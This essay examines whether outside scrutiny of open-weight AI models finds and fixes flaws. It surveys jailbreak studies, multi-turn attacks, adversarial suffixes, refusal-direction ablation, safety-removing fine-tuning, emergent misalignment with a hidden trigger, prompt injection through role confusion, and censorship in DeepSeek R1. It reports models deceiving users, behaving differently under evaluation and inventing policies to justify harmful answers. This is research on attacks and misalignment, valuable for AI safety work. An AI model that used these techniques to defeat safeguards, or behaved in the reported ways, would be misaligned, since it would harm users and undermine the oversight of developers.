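Zuckerberg emphasized competition in his 2024 letter, tracing his support for openness to Meta's long conflict with Apple, which restricts what Meta can build for the iPhone and takes a share of its revenue. Özcan and colleagues add that a developer may give a model away to increase demand for its other products. Developers also appeal to national interest. Mistral presents open weights as a route to French sovereignty in AI, while OpenAI and Zuckerberg want American models to spread.

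Cost and customisation matter to users. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to run on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and said that open models help smaller organisations that can't afford proprietary ones. Users can also keep confidential data on their own machines, which is valuable to a hospital or a bank whether or not the model has undiscovered flaws.

Privacy can weaken the many-eyes argument. Meta said in 2023 that its teams would learn by seeing how others used Llama 2, but a developer can see little of what happens on other people's computers. If a model fails inside a hospital's private system, the developer will hear about it only if the hospital reports it.

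Research access comes closest to the many-eyes argument because it lets skilled people examine the model. But researchers may use open weights to study how neural networks work in general, without finding a flaw that the developer could fix. OpenAI, for example, hoped that researchers would use the written-out reasoning of its gpt-oss models to develop ways of monitoring for misbehaviour. This could improve safety across the industry without changing gpt-oss itself.

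### How the US government weighed the claim

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, assessed the risks and benefits of open weights in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), after receiving 332 public comments. It accepted the early steps of the argument as possible, saying that open weights could let universities, non-profit organisations and individuals take part in safety research, help people identify vulnerabilities, and make third-party audits easier.

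The agency also noted that the same research could cause harm. Open models share properties with closed ones and are easier to manipulate, so experiments on open weights can show attackers how to exploit closed models. Defenders can learn from those experiments too, and a closed developer can respond by changing its own servers. Some of the safety benefit of studying an open model may therefore go to people who use closed models.

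NTIA counted only marginal benefits and risks, meaning those beyond what closed models, other technologies and existing open models would produce anyway. This standard is hard for the many-eyes argument to meet, because finding a flaw is not a marginal benefit of open weights if ordinary prompts would have exposed the same flaw in a closed model. Özcan and colleagues attribute to some developers the belief that public scrutiny finds more than internal testing alone. That belief doesn't meet the standard either, because a closed developer can also invite outside testers.

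The agency found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. It recommended that the government support outside research, monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. It also warned that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after developers had released the dangerous models. This is a problem for the many-eyes argument, because most outside scrutiny comes after release, which the developer can't reverse.

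### What critics replied

Columbia Journalism Review reports that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, thinks open source works well for operating systems but that people can't scrutinise AI models in the same way. His objection is a good reply to Zuckerberg's use of software history, but it doesn't show that access to weights is useless, since outsiders can test a model without reading its weights.

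Other critics focused on what happens after release. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button", and OpenAI conceded much the same about its own models. Zuckerberg's point about easy upgrades therefore applies only to people who want to upgrade.

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, told TIME that attackers need to get lucky only once, while defenders need to get lucky every time. He said a virus can kill within days, while a treatment can take years to deploy. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, objected that large actors are not always benevolent and that authoritarian states could use Llama to strengthen their hold on power. He also thought AI-powered attacks would do the most damage in countries with weak institutions and few resources. Both were mainly answering the claim that powerful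 defenders will restrain bad actors. They could be right about that even if public scrutiny does make models less likely to cause accidental harm.

Critics also questioned Meta's motives. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) reported the suspicion that Meta had embraced openness because it came late to the AI race. TIME noted that the 2024 letter appeared while lawmakers in California and Washington were considering limits on open releases. Chan and Ortutay's *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (2026) reported that even Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who supports open-source AI, thought only Meta would gain if everybody used its systems. Zuckerberg had made a similar accusation against closed developers in 2024, suggesting that they warn about open models because they make their money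 by selling access.

Self-interest on either side doesn't settle whether scrutiny works, but it may matter more for whether developers fix the flaws that scrutiny finds, because fixing them costs money. A company that publishes weights to weaken its competitors gets that advantage on the day of release, whether or not it later fixes what outsiders find. In the 2026 essay, Zuckerberg said that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and check each release against them. But he did not commit to answering outside reports or correcting weights that Meta had already published.

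## What did outsiders find wrong with the safeguards of open-weight models?

Outsiders have repeatedly got past the safeguards of open-weight models, sometimes within days of release and often for very little money. Most of the weaknesses they found also affect closed models, because developers of both kinds rely on similar safety training. Researchers could often find a weakness with ordinary prompts. Access to the weights mattered more for explaining a weakness or removing the safeguards altogether.

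### What prompts revealed

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, on 20 January 2025. Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania ran an automated search for jailbreaks on 50 harmful requests and succeeded on all of them. *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) reported the result in Fortune on 2 February, 13 days after the release.

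Cisco drew the requests at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful behaviours that includes cybercrime and misinformation. People helped verify the jailbreaks, and the whole test cost less than $50. The attack success rate was the share of requests for which the search found a jailbreak. It doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would have got a harmful answer, or whether the answers were accurate enough to be dangerous.

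R1 did worst of the models that Cisco compared, but not by much. SecurityWeek gives an attack success rate of 26% for OpenAI's o1 and between 36% and 96% for the others, which ITPro lists as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. According to Futurism, the 96% was for Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight model. That is 48 of 50 requests, two fewer than R1, and the difference is too small to rank the two models. A reader pointed out in a comment on Cisco's post that GPT-4o, a closed model, had reached 86%.

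Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have compromised R1's safety. The comparison gives little support to this, since Llama 3.1 did almost as badly without those methods. DeepSeek may instead have put little work into safeguards. o1's score shows that developers could do much better at the time, so R1's result was partly DeepSeek's own failure. But automated jailbreaks worked at least sometimes on every model in the test, open or closed. The test needed only prompts, so Cisco could run it on closed models too.

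*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a larger study that Cisco published in November 2025, tested eight open-weight models in two ways. In the single-turn test, each model received 1,024 separate prompts. In the multi-turn test, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, played an attacker that adapted to the tested model's replies, usually over five to ten turns. It pursued 96 harmful goals using five general strategies, and it also judged whether each attack had worked.

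| Model | Developer | Released | Success with one message | Success over a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | July 2024 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | December 2024 | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | April 2025 | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | August 2025 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | December 2024 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Z.AI | July 2025 | 7.4% | 48.4% |
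| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Google | March 2025 | 15.3% | 25.9% |

The average success rate rose from 13% for single messages to 64% for conversations. Chang and colleagues describe the increase as twofold to tenfold, but their figures range from 1.7 times for Gemma to 8.5 times for Phi-4.

Even the low single-message rates understate the risk, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 6.4% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts worked would be 1 − (1 − 0.064)^20, or about 73%. Real attempts aren't independent. A model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again, so the true figure could be much lower.

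Chang and colleagues attribute the differences between models mainly to their developers' priorities. Meta expects companies that build on Llama to add their own protections, and Mistral acknowledged that Large 2 had no moderation mechanisms. The researchers attribute Gemma's low score to Google's emphasis on safety. But this version of Gemma has only a billion parameters, against 70 billion for the Llama model, so it may have been too weak to carry out some harmful tasks over a long conversation. Cisco tested several versions of gpt-oss in 2026 and found that a model's size affected its resistance to attack more than whether OpenAI had adapted it for safety work.

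The exact percentages are also uncertain. Chang and colleagues warn that an AI judge makes mistakes in both directions and that repeating the test might give different results. They report 499 conversations across all the models, which would average only about 62 per model. Cisco also has a commercial interest in the results. It ran the test with a product it sells, and it says the findings are meant to inform readers of "the value of professional AI security solutions". The prompts came from its private database, so developers can't rerun the whole test. Still, the single-message result for gpt-oss-20b is close to OpenAI's own, so Cisco is less likely to have greatly exaggerated that figure.

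This kind of weakness had been reported before the study. Microsoft researchers published Crescendo, one of the five strategies, in April 2024, before any of the eight models was released. All eight developers, including Microsoft, therefore released models vulnerable to a publicly known type of attack, so the problem in this case was not a lack of discovery.

Cisco later found the same weakness in closed models. Its *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) reports that conversational attacks succeeded between 7.9% and 88.3% of the time across 15 closed models. The prompts and counting method had changed, so the two studies' averages aren't comparable, but the worst closed models also had serious trouble with long conversations.

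The 2026 study also found exceptions to the earlier conclusion that conversations are always more dangerous. Google's Gemini 3 Pro went from 18% with single messages to 73% in conversation, but all three of Amazon's Nova models did better in conversation. Switching on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was associated with a drop of 45 percentage points. Current safety training generally leaves models vulnerable to long conversations, but a developer's choices seem to determine how vulnerable they are.

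### Attacks that moved from open models to closed ones

Two years earlier, researchers had used open weights to find attacks that prompting alone would probably have missed. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, published on 27 July 2023, Andy Zou, Zifan Wang and colleagues used gradients to search for strings of text that, when added to a harmful request, made a model more likely to comply. Many of the strings looked like gibberish, and a person would have been unlikely to think of them.

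Zou and colleagues developed these strings on small open models, mainly Vicuna, a chatbot that university researchers had built from Meta's first Llama model and released in March 2023. The same strings also worked on closed models whose gradients the researchers couldn't see. Their strongest results counted an attack as successful if any of several strings worked. By that measure, GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to about 87% of requests, GPT-4 to about 47%, Google's PaLM 2 to about 66% and Anthropic's Claude 2 to about 2%. They also ran the attack directly on Llama 2, which Meta had released nine days before the paper appeared, and broke its safeguards on more than half of the requests.

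The transfer was surprising because the developers had trained these models separately. It meant that safety training could leave similar gaps in different models, and that keeping a model's weights secret gave limited protection if attackers could develop their attacks on a similar model. Zou and colleagues suggested one reason the OpenAI models were so vulnerable. Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, so it may have picked up some of the same weaknesses.

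Later work found that these attacks were less universal than the 2023 paper's title suggested. Nicholas Meade, Arkil Patel and Siva Reddy tested this type of attack on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024). Strings developed on one model often failed on another, so a single string could not unlock every chatbot. Models trained on people's preferences between answers were much harder to attack.

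But the broader conclusion, that attackers can search for inputs that safety training didn't cover, has held up. In an October 2025 paper cited by Chang and colleagues, Milad Nasr and others tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and related attacks. Fixed sets of attacks had often succeeded close to 0% of the time, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

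This is good evidence for part of the many-eyes argument. The researchers needed gradients, which open models supplied, and their results were relevant to systems with far more users than Vicuna. Zou and colleagues told the affected companies about the work before publishing it. The evidence also fits NTIA's concern, since a malicious person could have run the same experiments and told nobody.

### A simple switch for refusal

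Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso and colleagues found a pattern across a model's activations that was strong when the model was about to refuse and weak when it was about to help. They described the work online in April 2024 and published it that June as *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. The "direction" in the title is this pattern.

The correlation didn't show that the pattern caused refusals, so the researchers changed the pattern. The model mostly stopped refusing harmful requests when they suppressed it, and refused harmless ones when they added it artificially. Most of the model's other abilities hardly changed. The result held in 13 chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, from Meta, Google, Alibaba and the Chinese company 01.AI. The models included Llama 3, which Meta had released in April 2024.

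Safety training seems to have left the models' dangerous knowledge in place and added a fairly simple mechanism that controls whether they use it. Models from four developers shared this property, so a bug in one company's training process can't explain it. It would have been reasonable to expect a more thorough change, such as weaker knowledge of weapons or caution spread across many mechanisms.

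In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Wollschläger, Jannes Elstner and colleagues revised the details of earlier work. They found several independent directions that could control refusal, as well as families of related ones, so a developer couldn't solve the problem by finding and protecting a single direction. Their result still supports the earlier conclusion that people with the weights can turn refusal off without destroying the model's usefulness.

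Outsiders could not have done this experiment on a closed model through a chat window, so its result is one of the clearest examples of a safety finding that depended on open weights. The finding gave defenders a better idea of what to fix, but it also gave a practical tool to people who wanted models without refusals, and they soon started sharing modified copies, often labelled "abliterated". In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk published on 30 November 2025, MIT researcher Stephen Casper said that his search of Hugging Face for "abliterated" and "uncensored" found about 7,000 models that people had explicitly altered to have no safeguards (Casper, 2025). Many of these are probably variants of the same few originals, and the number doesn't show how many people use them or for what.

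### How little retraining it takes

In October 2023, several groups showed that a small amount of fine-tuning could undo a developer's safety work. Their main target was Llama 2, which had been released about eleven weeks earlier.

Xianjun Yang, Xiao Wang and colleagues reported in *Shadow Alignment* (2023) that retraining a model on 100 harmful examples, using one hour on a graphics processor, was enough to remove its safeguards. The method worked on all eight models they tried, from five organisations, and the models could still answer ordinary questions. Later the same month, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) that they had removed most refusals from the largest version of Llama 2 on a budget of less than $200. The retrained model refused only about 1% of harmful requests in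 their tests.

Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues found the same problem in a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. About six weeks after OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune it through its servers in August 2023, they showed that ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, could largely remove its safeguards. Their paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), also reported that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data made models somewhat less safe, although the effect was much smaller. A company that adapts a model to its own customer service records might weaken the safeguards without noticing.

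The same thing happened in open and closed models from many developers, so this looks like a weakness in the whole approach. Qi and another group of colleagues proposed an explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). They found that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a model's answer. It makes the model likely to open with a refusal, but does much less to stop it from continuing once it has started to comply, so retraining only has to change those first few words. This would also help explain the strings that Zou and colleagues found, which worked by making the model more likely to begin by agreeing.

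Removing safeguards took less computing time as fine-tuning methods improved. Dmitrii Volkov reported in *Badllama 3* (July 2024) that he could strip the safety training from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in one minute and from the 70-billion-parameter version in half an hour, using a single graphics processor. The models had come out three months earlier.

Developers and academics have tried to make trained-in safeguards harder to remove, without much success. Casper said in his 2025 talk that the best methods applied after pre-training withstand "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred at best" steps of hostile fine-tuning. A step is one round of adjustments to the weights, and someone with a rented processor can easily run hundreds. OpenAI considered removal a realistic possibility, so it tested a deliberately retrained copy of gpt-oss before releasing the model. The earlier findings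 therefore had some influence, because OpenAI judged the model by what it could do after an attacker had removed its refusals.

A company that offers fine-tuning of a closed model on its own servers can screen the training data, test the resulting model or close a customer's account. The developer of an open model can't do any of this once a copy is on someone else's computer.

### Emergent misalignment

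In the retraining studies, researchers mostly got the behaviour they trained for, but *Emergent Misalignment*, published by Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues on 24 February 2025, reported behaviour they hadn't expected. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant, asked for help with programming, supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. The examples contained nothing about violence, politics or the relationship between humans and AI.

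The retrained model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. It sometimes claimed that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice or acted deceptively. On a selected set of open-ended questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training a model to behave badly in one narrow way made it behave badly more broadly.

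The researchers ran several comparisons to find out why training on insecure code had made the model broadly misaligned. A model trained on secure code stayed normal, so fine-tuning on code was not itself the cause. In another version, the user explicitly asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's code was the same, but the model trained on it did not become broadly misaligned. The effect seems to have depended on whether the insecure code looked like a betrayal of the user. They also trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the request. It behaved badly only when the phrase was present, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have missed the problem.

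Betley and colleagues compared the model they had trained on insecure code with a jailbroken model, which had been trained to accept harmful requests. The insecure-code model was more likely to refuse such requests, but also more likely to show hostile attitudes on its own. A test that measures only refusals could therefore give it a fairly good score.

The discovery was not mainly a product of open weights. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o, a closed model that the researchers could retrain through a paid interface OpenAI had opened to customers in August 2024. They also found it, at lower rates, in open models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, released in November 2024. At first, the effect could plausibly have been peculiar to GPT-4o or to insecure code.

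Tests on open models made it much more likely that emergent misalignment is a general risk of fine-tuning. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect in three open-weight families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma. They fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice instead of code. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, small enough for a student to study on modest equipment.

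OpenAI's researchers studied emergent misalignment in GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and linked it to internal features associated with toxic or villainous characters. They reported that fine-tuning on a few hundred benign examples could largely reverse the misalignment. OpenAI could do this work because it had full access to its own model. Outsiders would have needed open weights to look for similar features, so openness mattered here mostly because it determined who could help explain the misalignment.

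### OpenAI's contest

The contest for gpt-oss-20b was an unusually direct attempt to get many people to look for flaws in one open-weight model. It opened on 5 August 2025, the day OpenAI released the model, and closed three weeks later. According to Infosecurity Magazine, contestants could submit up to five separate issues, and the judges considered how severe, broad, new and reproducible each one was. OpenAI was especially interested in failures much subtler than ordinary jailbreaks, such as deception, sabotage and finding shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task.

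More than 5,900 people took part in OpenAI's red-teaming challenge, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), a notice from MCML, a German machine-learning centre whose researchers did well. Teams submitted just over 600 entries. Only ten people had sent Ranum feedback on his free firewall toolkit. People who join a contest already intend to test something, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but prize money and a deadline seem to produce more scrutiny than free access alone.

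Roe, Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago spent about 15 hours attacking gpt-oss-20b and judged it exceptionally robust to jailbreaks that use only prompts. They noticed that when the model did comply with a harmful request, its written reasoning sometimes included an invented policy that allowed the answer.

OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to reason about its safety rules before answering, which should help it handle unfamiliar requests. Some of the recognised entries found weaknesses in that reasoning. A team led by Shuo Chen placed in the top 20 with a project on how attackers could subvert this kind of safeguard. Holistic AI said it finished in the top ten.

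Charles Ye and Jasmine Cui found that the model could mistake an outsider's text for its own reasoning and then trust it. The following March, they and Dylan Hadfield-Menell developed the work into a paper, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026). It reports that attacks based on this confusion succeeded more than 80% of the time on both gpt-oss models and on OpenAI's closed o4-mini, and between 17% and 52% of the time on three closed GPT-5 models. Plain harmful requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded 4% of the time or less.

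Ye and colleagues needed only prompts for the attack, but they used the model's activations to explain why it worked. They found that models identify who is speaking largely by the style of the text, even when its label gives a different source. When they kept an attack's argument but rewrote it in a different style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. They therefore think training a model to recognise particular attacks won't solve the underlying problem. All the models in their main attack tests came from OpenAI, so those tests alone can't show how far the weakness extends to other developers' models.

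Some contest findings were less solid. An entrant who writes as ndurner received an honourable mention, partly for evidence that the model behaved inconsistently when it appeared to be under evaluation. In *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, he explained that a chart in his entry had used the wrong baseline, which reversed the direction of one effect. He also found that results varied greatly between the companies hosting the model and even between runs, and he dropped some findings that had looked convincing until he did the statistics. People who download the same weights may therefore see different behaviour when they run them.

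Fifteen teams presented their work at a closing workshop, according to the same entrant (ndurner, *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*). OpenAI had promised a report and test cases, but more than a year later they are hard to find, and the company may not have published them. Some entrants released their own papers and code, but these are a poor substitute for a checked collection of test cases that any developer could run on a new model.

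OpenAI later worked on the weakness that Ye and Cui had reported, at least in its closed models. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (15 July 2026) describes an automated attacker that the company uses to find flaws and train against them. It credits an early version with discovering a "novel class" of attack that used fake reasoning. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

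The outsiders probably found this weakness before OpenAI did. OpenAI says it trained its series of automated attackers over the six months before July 2026, while Ye and Cui had entered their finding in OpenAI's contest by the end of August 2025. GPT-5.1, released that November, was still highly vulnerable to this kind of attack.

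## What did outsiders find about political censorship in Chinese open-weight models?

Reporters found the most obvious political censorship in DeepSeek's R1 within about a week of its release. Other outsiders took months longer to show that the censorship was in the weights, map the topics it covered, and notice that it might affect nonpolitical tasks such as writing code. Most of these discoveries required only prompting the model. Open weights mainly helped researchers separate what the model did from what DeepSeek's servers did.

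State-aligned framing is harder for users to notice than a refusal. The model fluently presents a government's official account without saying that anything was left out, so users may not realize that something is missing, especially if the subject is new to them.

DeepSeek may have trained R1 to behave this way in order to comply with Chinese content rules, but the behavior is still a flaw for anyone who wants an accurate answer.

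### The first week

The Guardian published a test of DeepSeek's system on 28 January 2025, eight days after the company released R1. According to the headline, the system worked well until reporters asked about Taiwan and Tiananmen Square, where the Chinese army crushed pro-democracy protests in 1989. The American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike later cited the test as early research in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The news site Cybernews also confirmed the censorship in January, and its headline mentioned a workaround.

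People could see the censorship on DeepSeek's website without having the weights, but they couldn't tell whether the model was censoring itself or a separate filter was blocking its answers. Earlier Chinese chatbots had mostly shown censorship on the web, so it might have disappeared when someone ran R1 on their own computer.

### Censorship in the weights

About four months after R1's release, *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reported that the model censored political answers even when people ran it without DeepSeek's servers. The researchers believed R1 was the first model to do so. They needed open weights for this finding, to rule out a hidden filter.

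The researchers wanted to study what they called local censorship, where one model withholds an answer that others give, as distinct from the refusals that nearly all developers train into their models, such as for bomb-making. An existing collection of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects included prompts that triggered both. OpenAI's o3-mini-high censored about 83% of them because many were harmful requests that happened to mention China.

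They therefore built their own collection in four steps:

1. They gathered 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, using an archive kept by the independent news organisation China Digital Times. From these they drew up 96 categories of sensitive subjects.
2. They had GPT-4o write 1,164 questions and searched two public datasets, each with about 85 million posts from Twitter or Reddit, for questions that people had asked.
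3. They removed any question that at least one of three comparison models flagged as unsafe.
4. They put the remaining questions to R1 and kept only those it censored.

This left about 10,030 questions in English, nine tenths of them from social media. The researchers had removed every question R1 answered properly, so this count doesn't measure how often R1 censors. To measure the rate, they had another model write 30 new questions for each category. R1 censored all 30 in 66 of the 96 categories, and more than 90% in 86 of the 96. The least censored category was the Great Leap Forward, where R1 censored two thirds of the questions.

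R1 openly refused only 2.7% of the 10,030 questions. It gave the other 97.3% a stock answer favourable to China. Asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times and that reunification would surely come. Counting only refusals would therefore have missed nearly all of the censorship.

In both kinds of answer, R1 skipped its usual written reasoning. When the researchers started the reasoning for it with the words "Okay, the user is asking", repeating them if necessary, R1 reasoned and gave a full answer to 97.86% of the questions. It still had most of the information, just as the models Arditi and colleagues studied still had dangerous knowledge when their refusals were switched off. R1 also summarised and translated articles on sensitive subjects without any sign of censorship, so direct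 questions seem to have been the main trigger for it.

R1 censored 99.6% of the questions when they were translated into Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. The rate in English was 100% only because the researchers had selected the questions in English.

### Why DeepSeek-V3 looked less censored

DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that DeepSeek released in December 2024 and used in making R1, censored 13.4% of the 10,030 questions. Because of the same selection, this does not show that R1 was more than seven times as censored as V3.

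Suppose two models each censor a random half of all questions. If a researcher keeps only the questions the first model censored, the first will score 100% and the second 50%, even though both censor at the same rate. V3 probably censors less than R1, since selection alone is unlikely to produce a gap this large, but the size of the difference is unknown. Naseh and colleagues also ran V3 through Microsoft's Azure service, whose settings could have affected the answers. The 2,880 questions they wrote to measure R1's rate would make a fairer test, because they didn't choose them based on R1's answers.

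QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions. Alibaba censored the same model much more strictly on its own website. The low figure for the downloadable version suggests that a Chinese developer could release weights with little of R1's censorship, although a count of clear refusals may miss answers that repeat the official account.

### Can a smaller model inherit it?

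DeepSeek also released six smaller models made by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. It started from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen and trained them on about 800,000 samples. Naseh and colleagues found that these models censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of the questions that R1 censored.

R1's censorship could easily have passed to another model through training data. The researchers added 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 training examples in mathematics and other subjects, then trained a small Qwen model on the combined set. The new model censored its answers to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan. Its scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed, so an ordinary capability test wouldn't have revealed the censorship. The model also censored answers about some other Chinese political subjects that the 30 examples hadn't covered.

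Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, found that the distilled 70-billion-parameter model based on Llama refused to discuss a wide range of politically sensitive topics, whereas Naseh and colleagues had found almost no censorship in it. The two groups used different questions and different definitions of a refusal, which may explain part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. Anyone can download the model, so someone could settle the matter by running both sets of questions on the same copy.

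### Finding topics that nobody listed

All the tests so far depended on guessing what R1 might censor. Rager and colleagues, who also published in May 2025, wanted a method that would find forbidden topics without starting from a list. They repeatedly tried the obvious approach of asking the distilled R1 what it wouldn't discuss, but its answers included subjects such as fraud and weapons and none of the politically sensitive ones.

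They had more success when they wrote the beginning of the model's answer themselves, a technique called prefilling. If the answer already starts with a claim to remember the full list of forbidden topics, the model tends to continue the list. Their program works in a loop:

1. It starts from the phrase "a sensitive topic" and prefills an answer so that the model lists related topics.
2. It takes the first ten and removes any that repeat earlier ones.
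3. It has the model write six requests about each new topic, then submits them as ordinary requests without prefilling.
4. If the model refuses at least half, the program records the topic as forbidden and uses it to search for more.

The third step matters because a model can make up forbidden topics when a researcher forces it to list them. The program counts only topics that the model then refuses to discuss.

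Rager and colleagues checked the method on Tulu 3, whose developers had published its safety training data. The program recovered 83% of the 36 topics in that data, compared with 77% for direct questions. This is a small improvement, and direct questions needed fewer prompts. The program was much more useful on the distilled R1, where it found refusals about Taiwan, Tibet, protests, human rights, the Covid pandemic and censorship itself.

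Rager and colleagues also looked at the empty reasoning that Naseh and colleagues had noticed. It accompanied 96% of refusals in their sample, so it might have been causing them. But when they forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three. The empty reasoning seems to be mostly a sign of censorship and to cause few refusals itself. It also appeared before short, innocent answers, so its presence doesn't reliably indicate censorship.

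Their most surprising result concerned a version of R1 that the American company Perplexity had retrained to remove censorship. Tests with a fixed set of questions had found no censorship in the retrained model. The program found ten groups of politically sensitive topics that a compressed copy of it, which stores each weight in eight bits, still refused to discuss. The uncompressed copy refused none of the ten.

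A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had tested the uncompressed model but was serving the compressed one to customers. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. This case fits the many-eyes argument well, because outsiders found a flaw that Perplexity's tests had missed, and the company fixed it.

Open weights helped researchers find forbidden topics but weren't necessary. Rager and colleagues could run their program on the closed model Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic's interface allowed prefilling. They couldn't run it through the interfaces of OpenAI, Google or xAI. Comparing the compressed and uncompressed copies was much easier with weights that the researchers could run themselves.

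*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports a case in which an AI agent's answer broke off while it was explaining this research to a user. A sentence in Chinese then appeared, declining to answer for now and suggesting another subject, followed by an error message. Either the model or a filter at the company hosting it could have caused this, and R1's first users faced the same uncertainty.

### What the visible reasoning gave away

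Some researchers found subtle censorship without using the weights. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, tested R1 through DeepSeek's API in February and March 2025, one to two months after its release. They asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on each of 646 subjects from the China Digital Times archive. For comparison, they also asked about 20 subjects that had little to do with China, such as global warming and the September 11 attacks.

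Only 12 of the 646 prompts produced no answer. DeepSeek's system rejected four with the message "Content Exists Risk" and returned a blank for the other eight. It answered the other 634 and let users read its reasoning. In 72 cases, or about 11%, the reasoning discussed the subject but the final answer contained none of the words that named it. This never happened with the comparison subjects.

Qiu and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3 write answers from R1's reasoning, to estimate what R1 would have said if it had followed that reasoning. R1's actual answers tended to leave out references to transparency, government accountability and people organising themselves, and sometimes added language that resembled state propaganda.

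The word count is a crude measure because an answer can discuss a subject without naming it, or name it and give only the official account. So the figure of 72 may overstate complete evasion and understate censorship in general. V3 is also an imperfect standard, since it censored its answers to some of Naseh and colleagues' questions.

Qiu and colleagues couldn't determine whether the omissions came from the model or from something DeepSeek did before it returned the answer. Access to the weights would have helped answer this. R1 normally skipped its reasoning when it censored its answers to Naseh and colleagues' questions, but in Qiu and colleagues' audit it reasoned about every subject that DeepSeek's system let through. The different wording of the prompts could explain this difference, or DeepSeek's service could have behaved differently from the downloadable model.

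### Does mentioning Tibet make R1's code less secure?

On 20 November 2025, ten months after R1's release, CrowdStrike reported that the model wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, even though the subjects had nothing to do with the code.

The researchers prepared 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. Before each task, they told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code, and usually added a phrase about the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They combined each task with 120 such phrases and also tested it without one, which made 6,050 different prompts. Because a model's answers vary, they sent each prompt five times, or 30,250 prompts per model.

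CrowdStrike ran the full R1 model from its weights to avoid any filters in DeepSeek's app or API. It also tested several other models and published comparisons with two open-weight models from Western companies and the distilled R1 based on Llama.

A second AI model rated each piece of code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check these ratings, a CrowdStrike employee rated 85 randomly chosen answers by hand. The model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. Its F1 score, which combines the share of vulnerable code it caught with the share of the code it flagged that was actually vulnerable, was 0.89.

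R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added phrase, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is about eight more vulnerable answers in every hundred, an increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. CrowdStrike also reported significantly less secure code when the instructions mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China has banned.

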